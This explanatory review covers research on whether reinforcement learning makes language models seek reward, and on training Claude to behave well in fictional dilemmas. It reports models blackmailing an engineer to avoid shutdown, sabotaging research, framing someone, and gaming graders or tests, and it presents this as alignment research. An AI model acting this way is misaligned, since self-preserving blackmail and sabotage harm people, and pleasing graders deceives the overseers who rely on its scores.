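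The evidence that RL increases reward-seeking comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result would be ambiguous in this way, because they had to refine their own documents extensively before the method worked. Until someone tests more training runs, it is safer to conclude that RL can make a model seek reward than that it usually does.

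### Why variety may favour pleasing the grader

In earlier experiments, varying the training tasks helped when the shortcut failed on some of them. Reward-seeking works on every task that has a grader, so varying the tasks may reinforce it instead.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. A trait can be anything that some of a model's attempts have and others lack, such as checking an answer or reasoning about the grader. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

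A simpler rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), inspired by population genetics, helps to explain the idea. The rule predicts how quickly a behaviour spreads from how common it is and how much extra reward it earns:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts with the behaviour, $L$ is the log-odds of that share, $g$ is the extra reward that the behaviour earns on average, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. We can derive the formula for a choice between two behaviours. Attempts with the behaviour score $(1-\pi)g$ above the overall average, and the others score $\pi g$ below it. Training raises the first behaviour in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)g$ and lowers the second by the same amount. Adding the two effects gives the factor of 2.

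A behaviour found in 1% of attempts therefore spreads slowly at first, even if its reward is high. With an extra reward of 0.5, its log-odds grow in proportion to 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.005. A behaviour found in 20% of attempts starts faster even with an extra reward of only 0.05, because 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 is 0.008. Beam's developers found that combining a behaviour's initial frequency with its extra reward predicted changes during RL better than frequency alone. They used such predictions to design filters and rewards that suppressed unwanted habits, such as needless formatting.

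Now suppose that a developer can afford 1,000 attempts, divided equally among a number of environments. Each environment has its own narrow trick, which appears in 10% of attempts there and is useless elsewhere. Reward-seeking appears in only 1% of attempts, but it works everywhere. If both earn the same extra reward, then at the start of training the number of attempts that strengthen each is:

| Number of environments | Attempts that strengthen each narrow trick | Attempts that strengthen reward-seeking |
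|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

The narrow trick has a large lead with one environment, but with 100, each trick gets only one useful attempt while reward-seeking still gets ten. If reward-seeking began ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments to match the tricks. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that enough variety could compensate for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking.

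However, trying to do what users want is also useful in every environment. Variety should favour it over narrow tricks for the same reason, and a pretrained model that has learned to act as an assistant may start with much more of it. If the graders always reward what users want, the two aims earn the same reward and the rule favours neither. Grading mistakes can give reward-seeking an advantage. For example, if it earns 0.4 more in the 5% of environments with a loophole, its average advantage is 0.02, which is small but pushes in the same direction throughout training.

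Training a model in varied environments can remove narrow tricks, but it can't by itself give the model the aim its developers intended. Adding environments with badly designed graders could even make the problem worse. Developers also need graders that reward what they intend, or training that shapes a model's aims without a grader.

### Teaching refusals or teaching reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model can use for blackmail. Two others tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

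The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat conversations, while in the dilemmas the model worked alone with tools. They think the unfamiliar situation made the model fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

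They first tried to fix the problem by training on cases like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and began by training the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. They then tried several ways of improving the responses, as well as a different kind of data in which users asked for advice. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across the three dilemmas.

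| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses that resist temptation | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users about difficult situations | 0% to 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had only a small effect. To get better reasoning, the researchers generated new responses with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training. The new responses showed the same actions as the old ones, but more of them included an explanation of why the alternative was wrong.

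The researchers also tried the opposite of inoculation. During training, they placed an instruction telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals before well-behaved responses. They report that this reduced misconduct by more because the model learned to behave well despite the instruction. As with inoculation, the context of an action affected what the model learned from it.

In the advice data, the user rather than the model faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. This data looks much less like the test, but 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it achieved the same result as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test.

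Most of the improvement, however, came from the content of the advice rather than the change of format. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

The strongest reason to prefer the advice data comes from a separate automated audit of many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in the audit, the same pattern as score inflation in schools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. Anthropic had trained it on similar dilemmas and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved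 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer kinds of training.

### Constitution documents and stories

Besides advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on ordinary-looking documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories described the character's reasons as well as its actions. Many were about everyday problems, such as setting boundaries in a difficult conversation, and none were written to target blackmail.

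A large set of documents and stories together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate differs from the 22% above because this experiment used a different model and only one of the dilemmas.) Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

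A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, like a student who memorizes a definition. Models that remembered more facts from the documents also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often, which is evidence that they were not only reciting. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so it had not entirely taken on the character it could describe.

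The benefits also lasted through later RL. But Kutasov and colleagues tested this with environments meant to make the model harmless, so the reward and the documents encouraged the same behavior. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, the situation MacDiarmid and colleagues studied.

Conduct in the dilemmas also improved faster when the training conversations were more varied. The researchers took conversations with harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, but left the users' requests unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that varied instructions prevent a model from relying on features that never change in training.

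### How far does alignment training carry over?

Reinforcement learning can also train good conduct directly. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. The trained model improved on several different alignment benchmarks. A narrow trick is unlikely to explain gains across different benchmarks, but a model that had learned what graders of conduct like might also do well on them.

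In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. GPT-OSS-20B improved on new subjects and on other tests of conduct, and resisted prompts meant to give it a bad character. Results for other models were much weaker. The researchers suspect that their data were not good enough for these models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

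The success Kutasov and colleagues report may not be typical either. They tried many versions of their data, and the first and most obvious one had only a small effect, even on the test it imitated. A developer who prepares the data less carefully could easily get a worse result.

The audit also leaves open whether the model learned the intended values or learned what graders of its conduct reward. Training on documents and stories involves no reward, so it encourages a model less directly to please a grader, but Claude models also go through RL. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

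Their method could help settle the question. Researchers could take a model before and after it trains on advice and constitution documents, then teach some copies of each version that the grader rewards honesty and others that it rewards finishing the task at any cost. If the training had instilled honesty, copies of the later version should keep their promises about equally often, whatever they were taught about the grader. A large difference between those copies would mean that the model's good conduct still depended on expecting a reward.
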